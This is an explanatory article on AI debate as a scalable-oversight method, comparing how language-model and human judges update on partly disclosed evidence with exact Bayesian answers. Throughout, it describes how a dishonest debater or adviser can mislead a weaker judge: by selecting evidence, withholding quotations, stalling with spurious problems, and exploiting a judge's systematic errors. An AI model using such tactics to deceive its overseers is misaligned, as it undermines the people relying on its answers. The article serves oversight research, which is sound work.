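# How language model judges update on partly disclosed evidence, compared with Bayesian inference

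## AI debate and what its judge has to do

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check. They had a human judge in mind, but in many later experiments and some training runs the judge is a language model, usually weaker than the debaters. Either kind of judge must reach a verdict or a probability from evidence that two interested parties chose to show. Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change a belief, gives an exact answer to many problems of this kind, so researchers can measure how far a judge's conclusion is from the correct one.

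### Supervising a system that knows more

Companies that build language models rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. This method depends on raters being able to recognise a good answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't do this, RLHF may only teach a model to sound truthful.

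Irving and colleagues group tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as labelling an image. With harder tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can still tell when a machine has done it well. With still harder tasks, the answer is too complicated for a person to follow even with an explanation, or contains a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell what the code will do by reading it. Researchers call the problem of correctly rewarding good behaviour in such cases "scalable oversight".

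Debate rewards a second AI system for pointing out flaws in the first system's answer. If an alleged flaw is spurious, the first system has a reason to show that. The exchange continues until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who said the most useful true thing. Only one agent can win, and training rewards nothing but winning. Neither agent has to lie, because the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

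Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears the full case for either place. The debate follows one line of argument through a larger tree of possible points and replies, and that line is informative about the whole tree only if each side has picked the best reply available. They compare this with the board game Go. A novice cannot assess a strong player's move, but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game, and the result is evidence about the move.

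They also give a theoretical reason for optimism, from computational complexity theory. If the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows manageably with the size of the question, it can handle the class of problems called NP by checking one system's answer. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger and that includes perfect play in many board games. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. In practice, the proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave to experiment.

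In most later experiments, unlike the original, the experimenter assigns the answers, so that one debater argues for the truth and the other for a falsehood. These experiments also need a way to keep the judge from already knowing the answer. Michael and colleagues used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation from the story, which was highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. A round could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge stated a probability for each answer before the debate and again on every turn, then either ended the session or accepted a small penalty for another round. Judges were scored on the logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, so they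 did best on average by reporting what they believed.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar procedure with language models as debaters. Both sides wrote at the same time for three rounds, with each argument limited to 150 words. Software checked each quotation against the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only quotations that passed.

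### Consultancy

To measure what the opponent contributes, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The adviser argues for the wrong answer in half the sessions, and the judge does not know which ones. The adviser gets twice the space a debater gets per turn, so the judge receives as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. The design imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which a person relies on one expert system that may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes ordinary chatbot use as similar, since a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

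Michael and colleagues used human debaters and advisers, and their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the consultancy errors. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and judges again did better in debate. Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy, while language model judges were right 76% of the time in debate and 54% in consultancy.

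These differences overstate what debate adds to everyday supervision, because a real adviser does not argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, called consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. They added a variant, open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have given. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise left forced arguments for wrong answers out of their comparison.

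### Why the judge is often a language model

Researchers use language models to judge debates mainly because human judges cost too much. Khan and colleagues paid for more than a thousand hours of human judging. Kenton and colleagues used language models as "stand-ins for human judges" on nine tasks, making about five million model calls, more than any panel of people could have matched. Irving and colleagues foresaw the shortage of human judging in 2018 and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They assumed that judging a debate takes less ability than conducting one.

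Training increases the need for verdicts further, because every practice debate requires one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. For every exchange, they sampled the judge's verdict eight times and used the average as the reward. They consider it natural for developers to use one generation of models to judge the next. UK AISI's sketch of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe also uses a simulated human judge to decide who wins. One of its key assumptions is that this judge rewards correct answers reliably enough.

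A model may not be a fair substitute for a human judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave people and models debates on little-known scientific and technological developments. The people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Some models improved, some did not change and some got worse. Part of the difference may come from what the models already knew, since several answered more than 80% of the questions correctly before reading any argument. The result is still a reason to study model judges directly rather than assume that findings about people apply to them.

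### What a correct update looks like

A judge's prior is the probability it gives to a claim before seeing the evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. In experiments where both answers are equally likely to be correct, the prior should be 50%. People start close to that. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges gave a prior between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

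What takes the judge from one to the other is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a certain kind of remark occurs in 70% of the stories in which a character turns out to be guilty and in 30% of those in which the character is innocent. The likelihood ratio of such a remark, for the claim of guilt, is 7:3. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

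posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 0.5 means odds of 1:1. Multiplying by 7:3 gives posterior odds of 7:3, or a probability of 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.70.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim is the natural logarithm of its odds, so a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a remark with a likelihood ratio of 7:3 adds about 0.85. A second remark with the same ratio adds another 0.85 if it is independent of the first, meaning that once we know whether the character is guilty, the presence of one remark doesn't change the probability of the other. Together, the two remarks raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.84. A remark with a ratio of 3:7 subtracts 0.85.

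The log-odds scale is useful for assessing judges because the same evidence should produce the same shift wherever the judge starts. A remark with a likelihood ratio of 7:3 should move a judge from 0.5 to 0.70, or from 0.2 to about 0.37. The second change looks smaller, but the two are equal in log-odds. Errors that look small as probabilities can also be large in log-odds. After the same remark, a judge who goes from 0.5 to 0.60 has moved less than half as far as the evidence warrants, and one who goes from 0.5 to 0.90 has moved more than two and a half times as far as it warrants.

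Calibration is a different standard that applies to a series of judgements. A judge is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Michael and colleagues found their human judges fairly well calibrated in debates, though overconfident when they were nearly certain. Good calibration does not show that a judge has used the evidence properly, because a judge who ignores the evidence and answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated if half the claims are true.

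The figure of 0.70 also depends on how the remark reached the judge. It is correct if somebody opened the story at random and found the remark there. If a debater searched the whole story for something incriminating, the exact answer depends on whether one computes a naive posterior, which treats the evidence as a random draw, or a strategic posterior, which accounts for the debater's choice.

### The image experiment of 2018

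The first experiment on debate used images instead of arguments, because language models in 2018 could not sustain a serious argument. Irving and colleagues took images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and showed them to two debaters but not to the judge. Each debater named a digit, one truthfully and the other falsely, and they then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, four or six in all. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misrepresent them. This makes the game a pure case of partial disclosure, in which the judge sees only part of the evidence and an interested party has selected it.

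The judge was a small neural network that the experimenters had trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It stayed fixed during the game. On random pixels, it identified the correct digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The debaters were search programs that looked ahead through possible moves and could query the judge freely, an approximation of very skilled play. After the last pixel, the debater whose claimed digit the judge scored higher won.

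| | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, lie free to change | Debate, answers fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| Six pixels | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The right-hand column gives the main result, from the version in which both debaters had to commit to a digit before either revealed a pixel. The experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. In the version shown in the middle column, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge favoured any wrong digit. The difference between the two columns is large because the honest debater can answer a declared lie, say that a 3 is an 8, with pixels that separate those two digits. Without a declaration, the same few pixels have to rule out nine alternatives at once.

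The judge was trained on random pixels but received pixels chosen by the debaters, and nothing in its training accounted for the difference. The honest debater still won most of the time, because it was choosing pixels too. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the ten digits, whereas successful lies in the debate were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, with a 5 passing as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels containing ink. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater could not reveal one. Other researchers repeated the game in 2026.

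Arguments in words are very different from images of digits, and the 2018 paper is cautious about generalizing from one to the other. It says people might judge arguments by their existing beliefs rather than by whether the reasoning holds. It also discusses arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence into a strong case, a particular concern because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. It suggests that debaters might have to state their confidence in each point.

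How much such failings matter depends on their pattern. If a judge overrates some pieces of evidence and underrates others at random, the mistakes help each side about equally often and tend to cancel over many debates. Systematic errors recur in the same direction, so they do not cancel, and a debater trained to win can learn to exploit them. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies this as a weak point of debate, because a procedure that would be safe with a judge who made only random mistakes may be unsafe with one who makes systematic mistakes. Debate may still favour the truth in that case if an honest opponent can show the judge what it has missed, as the honest player usually did in the image game.

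## The exact Bayesian answer when only part of an argument is shown

A remark that moves a judge's probability from 0.50 to 0.70 when it is picked at random may deserve less weight when a debater picks it. Calculating how much less requires a description of the whole argument, including the parts the judge never sees, and of how the debater chose what to show. The exact answer then follows from Bayes' rule and some addition.

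### Arguments as Bayesian networks

An argument structure consists of a claim, the pieces of evidence for and against it, and links showing how these bear on one another. A Bayesian network adds probabilities to this structure. The claim and each piece of evidence become nodes, and each node can take one of several values, such as true or false. An arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it directly. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The probability that all the nodes take a particular set of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

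A judge in a debate knows the values of only some nodes. The posterior comes from four steps:

1. Fix the nodes the judge has seen at the values it saw.
2. List every combination of values that the unseen nodes could have.
3. For each combination, multiply the table entries, once with the claim true and once with the claim false.
4. Add up the products for each case. The ratio of the two sums is the posterior odds.

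Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggested this representation for debates in which the arguments build on one another. They also warned that such networks are hard to obtain for real questions and require a lot of computation. Experimenters can avoid both problems by inventing small worlds and setting the probabilities themselves. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, used worlds with six yes-or-no reports, so a short program could work through all 64 possible patterns.

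### Evidence that shares a source

The links between pieces of evidence can matter as much as the evidence itself. Suppose a judge with a prior of 0.5 reads two newspaper articles that both support a claim. Each article is based on a report, and a report is favourable with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false.

If each article rests on its own independent report, the posterior is 0.84, the same as for two independent remarks of that strength.

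Now suppose both articles repeat the same report, which the judge has not seen. The network has an arrow from the claim to the report and one from the report to each article. The unseen report has two possible values, so step 2 gives two combinations. Both articles are favourable if the report is favourable, and neither is if the report is unfavourable. The probability of two favourable articles is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 if the claim is true, and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 if it is false. The posterior is 0.70, the same as after one article, so a judge who answers 0.84 has counted the same evidence twice.

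D'Ambrosio (2013), in *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty*, discusses Max Henrion's well-known example of double counting. A listener hears on the radio that the Chernobyl accident may have killed thousands of people, and believes it more firmly as other stations and newspapers say the same. The listener then learns that all the reports came from one unconfirmed telephone interview. D'Ambrosio's program raised the degree of belief from 0.7 to 0.91 after the second report and returned it to 0.7 once the common source was included. The rule used here would give 0.84 instead of 0.91 because it combines reports differently. The listener wrongly treated the reports as independent, and nothing in their wording would have revealed the mistake.

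Most real cases fall between independence and copying. Two journalists may talk to the same witness and each take their own notes, so the second article adds something, but less than a new witness would. Shao and colleagues quantify this in worlds where a source gives three reports, each correct with probability 0.65. They vary how strongly the correctness of one report is correlated with that of another. The table gives the evidential value of three reports that agree, and the posterior they warrant from a prior of 0.5 with no other evidence.

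| Correlation between reports | Equivalent number of independent reports | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.000 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.000 | 0.65 |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the value of the extra reports. A common remedy is to advise the judge to count each source once, but this gives the exact answer only in the bottom row and discards real evidence in the others. Shao and colleagues found that when the reports were independent, two language models that followed this advice strictly ended up further from the exact posterior.

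Adding up log-odds works only when the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013) argues that this condition holds only in extremely simple situations. The rest of this section assumes it because selecting which evidence to show causes problems even when the evidence is independent.

### Four reports, two of them shown

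Suppose that four investigators have each reported on a claim with a prior of 0.5. As before, a report is favourable with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the four are independent given the truth of the claim. A debater arguing for the claim has all four reports. The judge knows that there are four, and sees two, both genuine and both favourable. Consider three ways in which this could have come about:

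- *Random pair.* Chance picked which two reports the judge would see.
- *Best two.* The debater may show at most two reports, and shows two favourable ones whenever it has them.
- *All favourable.* The debater may show as many as it likes, and shows every favourable report it has and no others.

The debater may have had anything from zero to four favourable reports. We find the probability of each number by counting the ways it can occur. For example, two of the four reports can be favourable in 6 ways, so if the claim is true, the probability of exactly two is 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.2646. For each number, the right-hand columns of the table give the probability that the judge would see two favourable reports and nothing else.

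| Favourable reports held | Probability if claim true | Probability if claim false | Random pair | Best two | All favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0081 | 0.2401 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0756 | 0.4116 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2646 | 0.2646 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4116 | 0.0756 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2401 | 0.0081 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The posterior comes from multiplying each probability by the entry in the column for the disclosure rule, adding up the results for "true" and "false" separately, and comparing the two sums.

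If the pair is chosen at random, the sum is 0.2646/6 + 0.4116/2 + 0.2401 = 0.49 when the claim is true. When it is false, the sum is 0.2646/6 + 0.0756/2 + 0.0081 = 0.09. These equal 0.7² and 0.3² because the two unseen reports could have had either result, so their probabilities sum to 1. The posterior is 0.49/0.58 = **0.84**.

Under the best-two rule, the judge learns only that the debater had at least two favourable reports. This has probability 0.2646 + 0.4116 + 0.2401 = 0.9163 if the claim is true and 0.2646 + 0.0756 + 0.0081 = 0.3483 if it is false. The posterior is 0.9163/1.2646 = 0.72. The evidence still favours the claim, but a debater with a false claim can produce two favourable reports more than a third of the time.

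When the debater shows all its favourable reports, the judge learns that the debater had exactly two. This has a probability of 0.2646 under either hypothesis, and the posterior is 0.50. The two unseen reports must be unfavourable, and they cancel the two shown.

Here 0.84 is the naive posterior, and 0.72 and 0.50 are the strategic posteriors for two disclosure rules. In economics, *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) similarly defines a receiver's "naive belief" as the one it would hold if it thought the sender had disclosed every result it obtained. That definition also gives 0.84, because a judge who thinks only two reports exist would update on those two alone.

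The disclosure rule can reverse the direction of the update. Suppose a debater following the best-two rule shows only one favourable report. It would have shown a second if it had one, so the posterior is 0.0756/(0.0756 + 0.4116) = 0.16. The same report, drawn at random, would have raised the probability to 0.70.

The exact answer also depends on how many reports the debater could choose from. Under the best-two rule, two favourable reports warrant a probability of 0.78 if the debater had three to choose from, but only 0.54 if the debater had ten, because almost any debater can find two favourable reports among ten. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general problem, in which a sender sees N pieces of evidence and may show at most K, and proves that for any fixed K, the amount the receiver can learn approaches zero as N grows.

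The decline need not be steady, however. In the version that Farina and colleagues gave to 414 students, the sender could show up to three lettered balls drawn from one of two urns. In theory, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's answer rises from 0.70 when the sender has three balls to choose from to 0.85 with ten, then falls to 0.24 with fifty. With ten balls, a sender with a bad case often still cannot find three good ones, and showing poor ones reveals that the case is bad. With fifty, the same sender can nearly always find three good ones. The students acting as receivers became more sceptical as the number of balls to choose from grew, but less than they should have in theory.

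### Why the disclosure rule is part of the problem

The Monty Hall puzzle is the best-known problem of this type. A game-show host has hidden a car behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. The host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3, and would open door 3 with some probability *q*. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is then *q*/(1 + *q*). This is 1/3 if he chooses at random, 1/2 if he always prefers door 3, and 0 if he opens door 3 only when he must. Crossing out door 3 and treating the other two doors as equally likely is correct only in the second case, but the contestant sees the same open door in all three.

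Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, use such puzzles to examine when the naive calculation is correct. Their condition, taken from earlier work in statistics, is that a given disclosure must be equally likely in every situation consistent with it. A random pair meets this condition, since the judge sees reports 1 and 2 with probability 1/6 whatever the other two contain. The best-two rule fails it because the debater is certain to show reports 1 and 2 if only those are favourable, but shows them with probability 1/6 if all four are favourable and it has no preference among them.

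Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition rarely holds, even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. A debater who wants to win will almost always violate it, because what it shows depends on the rest of its evidence. But *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) points out that the condition holds automatically if the possible disclosures do not overlap, as when a rule requires the debater to show reports 1 and 2 whatever they contain.

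The exact posterior is therefore undefined without a disclosure rule. A study that compares judges with Bayes' rule has to specify whether its benchmark is naive or strategic and, if strategic, which rule it assumes. It should also report what the judge was told. It is unfair to penalize a judge for answering 0.84 instead of 0.50 if the judge was not told how the debater chose what to disclose. The judge in the 2018 image experiment was trained on random pixels, which prepared it for something like the naive calculation.

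A judge who doesn't know the debater's rule can still apply Bayes' theorem if it has a prior over the possible rules. It averages the probability of what it saw across those rules, rather than averaging the posteriors. If the three rules are equally likely, two favourable reports have an average probability of 0.557 if the claim is true and 0.234 if it is false, and the posterior is 0.70. The judge also learns which rule the debater is likely to be using. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a receiver who doesn't know how much data the sender has and must infer the amount and the truth together.

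Without even a prior over rules, there may be no single answer. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* considers a contestant who knows nothing about the host's habits, and finds that neither switching nor staying is strictly better for every habit the host might have. For the judge of the four reports, the corresponding result is a range from 0.50 to 0.84 across the three rules above.

The judge of a debate needs a model of how both debaters choose what to say. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes such a model in its formal account of an ideal judge, who has a probability for each debater's message given the truth and the evidence already available. The judge can then treat the choice of message itself as evidence. In practice, these probabilities are difficult to determine for an argument in ordinary prose.

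### How a sceptical judge can force full disclosure

Under some conditions, a debater who can withhold evidence but not fake it has no reason to hide anything, because the judge will be sceptical. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, as Ali, Kleiner and Zhang recount in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024).

Suppose the debater with four reports can now show as many as it likes, but plans to stay silent whatever they contain, so the judge remains at 0.50. A debater with three favourable reports would do better to reveal all four, which would move the judge to 0.84, and one with four favourable reports would get 0.97. Once both reveal their reports, silence means two favourable reports or fewer, and a judge who understands this drops to 0.28. A debater with two favourable reports would then rather reveal everything and get 0.50. Silence then means one or none and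 warrants 0.11, so a debater with one favourable report prefers to do the same and get 0.16. Only a debater with no favourable reports has nothing to gain by revealing them, so the judge can infer from silence that it has none.

Economists call this process unravelling. It supports the judge's assumption that any report the debater could have shown but didn't is unfavourable. In the example with no limit on disclosure, that assumption gives 0.50, and the reports the debater omits are as informative as the ones it shows.

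The argument depends on several conditions, and debates often fail to meet them.

The judge can treat omitted evidence as unfavorable to the debater only if the debater is free to show everything. The limits on words and quotations in debate experiments usually prevent this, so even an honest debater leaves out most of its evidence. Under such limits, the strategic answer is something like 0.72.

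The judge must also know what evidence the debater has. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the debater has no reports at all, which it cannot prove. Silence is then ambiguous and warrants a probability of 0.40. A debater with one favourable report prefers this to the 0.16 it would get by revealing everything, so it stays silent too. Dai and colleagues find a similar effect when a sender can run extra experiments in private. If the receiver knows the maximum number of experiments, the sender can disclose that many results, even worthless ones, to prove that it has hidden nothing. A receiver who is unsure of the maximum may remain suspicious whatever the sender discloses.

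Disclosing a report must not itself disadvantage the debater. If it uses up a turn, for instance, the debater may leave out a report that would have helped it only a little.

The judge must actually be sceptical. If it answers 0.84 whenever it is shown two favourable reports, a debater with exactly two has an incentive to hide the other reports. Farina and colleagues found that human receivers made this kind of error and were too optimistic about both concealed and selected evidence.

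Finally, the sender must want to push the receiver's belief in a known direction. Ali and colleagues give the example of a buyer who gains nothing by revealing how much she values a product, because the seller would then charge her that full amount. Debate usually meets this condition, since each debater wants the judge to believe its assigned answer.

### Kovařík and Carey's model of debate

Kovařík and Carey studied what happens when two opponents choose the evidence, rather than only one side, in a model based on the image experiment. The world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. The two debaters know every feature. Each announces an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They never lie about a feature because the opponent could point out the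 lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with the correct prior and updates by Bayes' rule, but makes the naive calculation, which ignores that the debaters chose the features. Each debater is rewarded for how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

If the question depends on N features or fewer, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the judge reaches the right answer and neither debater can do better than to announce it. If the question depends on even one more feature, the judge is no longer guaranteed to reach the right answer, and the error can be as large as possible.

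Kovařík and Carey describe some questions for which this happens. One is whether every statement on a long list is true. An honest debater who says yes has to reveal the whole list, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Another is whether an odd number of switches are on. The judge learns nothing useful until it has seen the last switch, so its probability stays at 0.5 until then. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an alarming but unlikely problem, so that the honest debater has to use a turn rebutting it.

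Debates are better behaved when each feature is independent evidence about a yes-or-no claim. The strength of a piece of evidence is then the size of the shift it causes in the judge's log-odds, and the shifts add up. Each debater has a pile of evidence that favours its side and does best by showing the strongest pieces in it, whatever the opponent does. After N rounds:

judge's log-odds = prior log-odds + (N strongest pieces for) − (N strongest pieces against)

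A judge who saw everything would add up both piles in full. The difference between the two is the evidence that nobody had time to show:

full-evidence log-odds − judge's log-odds = (leftover evidence for) − (leftover evidence against)

The judge is therefore exactly right if the points not shown on each side carry equal weight, even if that weight is large. It goes wrong when one side has many weak points and the other has a few strong ones, because the time limit cuts off the weak points.

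Suppose that three of the four reports are favourable and one is unfavourable, and that each debater may show two. The debater arguing for the claim shows two favourable reports. The opponent shows the unfavourable one and has only irrelevant points to add. Each report shifts the log-odds by 0.85, so the naive judge ends at 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85, or a probability of 0.70. All four reports together would justify a probability of 0.84, because the one not shown is favourable and would add another 0.85 to the log-odds. A strategic judge who knew that there were four reports could have inferred that the missing one was favourable, because an opponent with a second unfavourable report would have shown it.

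If the debaters show their strongest points first, the judge can also limit how wrong it might be, because no evidence a debater has left is stronger than the last piece it showed. Suppose ten pieces of evidence bear on a claim, each side has shown three, and the last piece from each side shifted the log-odds by 0.2. The four unseen pieces can shift the log-odds by at most 0.8 in total. A judge that assigns the claim a probability of 0.70 then knows that the full evidence would put it between 0.51 and 0.84.

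"Truth" in this model means the probability given all the evidence, so even a perfect debate can favour a false claim. The judge has correct probabilities for every piece of evidence. Kovařík and Carey list a judge with a biased prior among the complications left for later work.

### Measuring a judge's error

Once a study has chosen its benchmark, it can compare the judge's answer with the exact Bayesian answer. Three measures on the log-odds scale detect different faults.

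The *signed log-odds error* is the log-odds of the judge's answer minus the log-odds of the exact posterior. It is positive if the judge's probability for the claim is too high and negative if it is too low. If the exact answer is 0.70 and the judge's answer is 0.60, the error is 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44.

*Responsiveness* is the judge's change in log-odds divided by the change that Bayes' rule requires. If the same judge started at 0.50, its responsiveness is 0.41/0.85 = 0.48. A value of 1 means the judge updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and a value between 0 and 1 means it is too cautious. A value above 1 means it overreacts, and a negative value means it moves in the wrong direction.

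The *constant offset* is a shift that a judge makes regardless of the evidence, for example towards whichever answer comes first. A single problem cannot separate it from responsiveness. With answers to many problems, one can fit a straight line:

judge's change in log-odds = offset + responsiveness × required change in log-odds

An exact judge has an offset of 0 and a responsiveness of 1.

These faults affect debate verdicts differently. A judge that starts at 0.50 and responds half as much as it should still ends on the correct side every time. A judge with an offset of 0.4 towards the claim gets close cases wrong, always in the claim's favour. If the evidence warrants 0.45, for instance, it answers 0.55. Low responsiveness can also change the verdict when the prior is not 0.50. From a prior of 0.20, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6:1 warrants 0.60, but a judge with a responsiveness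 of 0.5 reaches only 0.38.

Averaging the signed errors over many problems cancels random errors and reveals any offset. But it can completely miss a judge's tendency to update too little. Such a judge gives the claim too low a probability when the evidence favours it and too high a probability when the evidence goes against it, and these systematic errors cancel if the two cases are equally common.

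When error is measured in log-odds, an answer of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite error. Shao and colleagues avoid this by taking the squared difference between the judge's probability and the exact posterior. But their measure loses the direction of the error and understates mistakes near certainty. It gives the same score to an answer of 0.90 when the posterior is 0.99 as to an answer of 0.50 when the posterior is 0.59, although the first error is more than six times as large in log-odds.

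All of these measures depend on the choice of benchmark. Suppose a judge sees two favourable reports out of four and answers 0.72. Its responsiveness is 0.57 against the naive posterior of 0.84, so it looks much too cautious. If the debater was following the best-two rule, the same answer is exactly right. If the debater showed every favourable report it had, the judge should not have moved at all. The required change is then zero, so responsiveness is undefined, and the signed error of 0.97 means that the judge believes the claim far too much.

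## The case that rival debaters correct a judge's errors

A judge can pick the right winner even when its probability estimate is badly wrong. Supporters of debate therefore argue that the judge does not have to compute a posterior, only to prefer the side with the better evidence. Two rival debaters make that easier, because each can reveal evidence the other withheld, and because many of the judge's errors affect both sides alike.

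### Why a wrong probability can give the right verdict

Suppose two independent pieces of evidence bear on a claim with a prior of 0.5. One favours the claim with a likelihood ratio of 4:1, and the other counts against it with a ratio of 1:2. On the log-odds scale, the first adds ln 4 (1.39) and the second subtracts ln 2 (0.69). Each debater shows the piece that helps its side, so a judge that applies Bayes' rule exactly ends with log-odds of ln 2, which is a probability of 0.67.

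Now suppose the judge gives every piece of evidence half the weight it deserves. Its final log odds are half of ln 2, or about 0.35, which is a probability of 0.59. This is lower than the correct probability of 0.67, but the judge still sides with the claim. The table compares this with consultancy, in which the judge sees only the piece its adviser chose and takes it at face value.

| What the judge sees | Probability at full weight | Probability at half weight |
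|---|---|---|
| Adviser for the claim shows ln 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Adviser against the claim shows ln 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Two debaters show both | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Both judges agree with whatever a single adviser argues, so correcting the weights would not change any verdict. When there are two debaters, both judges pick the better-supported side.

Some errors cancel completely. A judge impressed by confident prose might add 0.5 to the strength of any evidence either debater shows. The total is then (1.39 + 0.5) − (0.69 + 0.5), and the probability is still 0.67. With only one adviser, nothing would offset the extra 0.5.

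The verdict can also stay the same when the judge's errors on the two sides are unequal. One piece of evidence here is twice as strong as the other, so the verdict changes only if the judge gives the stronger piece less than half the weight it gives the weaker one. The opposing case depends on errors uneven enough to reverse the verdict. The argument also assumes an even prior.

An opponent can also save the judge from working out how a debater selects its evidence. A naive judge answers 0.84 instead of 0.50 when a debater shows two favourable reports and hides two unfavourable ones. If an opponent shows the other two, the log-odds sum to zero and the same judge answers 0.50 without knowing the disclosure rule. An opponent can also point out that two newspaper articles repeat a single report, which should lower the judge's answer from 0.84 to 0.70. For either correction to work, the opponent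 must know the relevant facts, have room to state them and convince the judge that they are true.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues tested disclosure almost directly, because the judge depended on the debaters for every fact about the story. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts, and a second model, which like the judge could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. The table compares the accuracy of judges in consultancy, in debate and with no help.

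| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap for model judges. Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts of the human judges' mistakes. In consultancy, judges most often erred because they failed to get the key quotations from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer, while in debate they most often erred because the honest debater had picked weak quotations. Debate therefore changed the main cause of error from withheld evidence to poor advocacy, which better debaters could in principle fix.

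Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters and found that more persuasive versions had a larger advantage when they had the correct answer. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater faced each other. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate.

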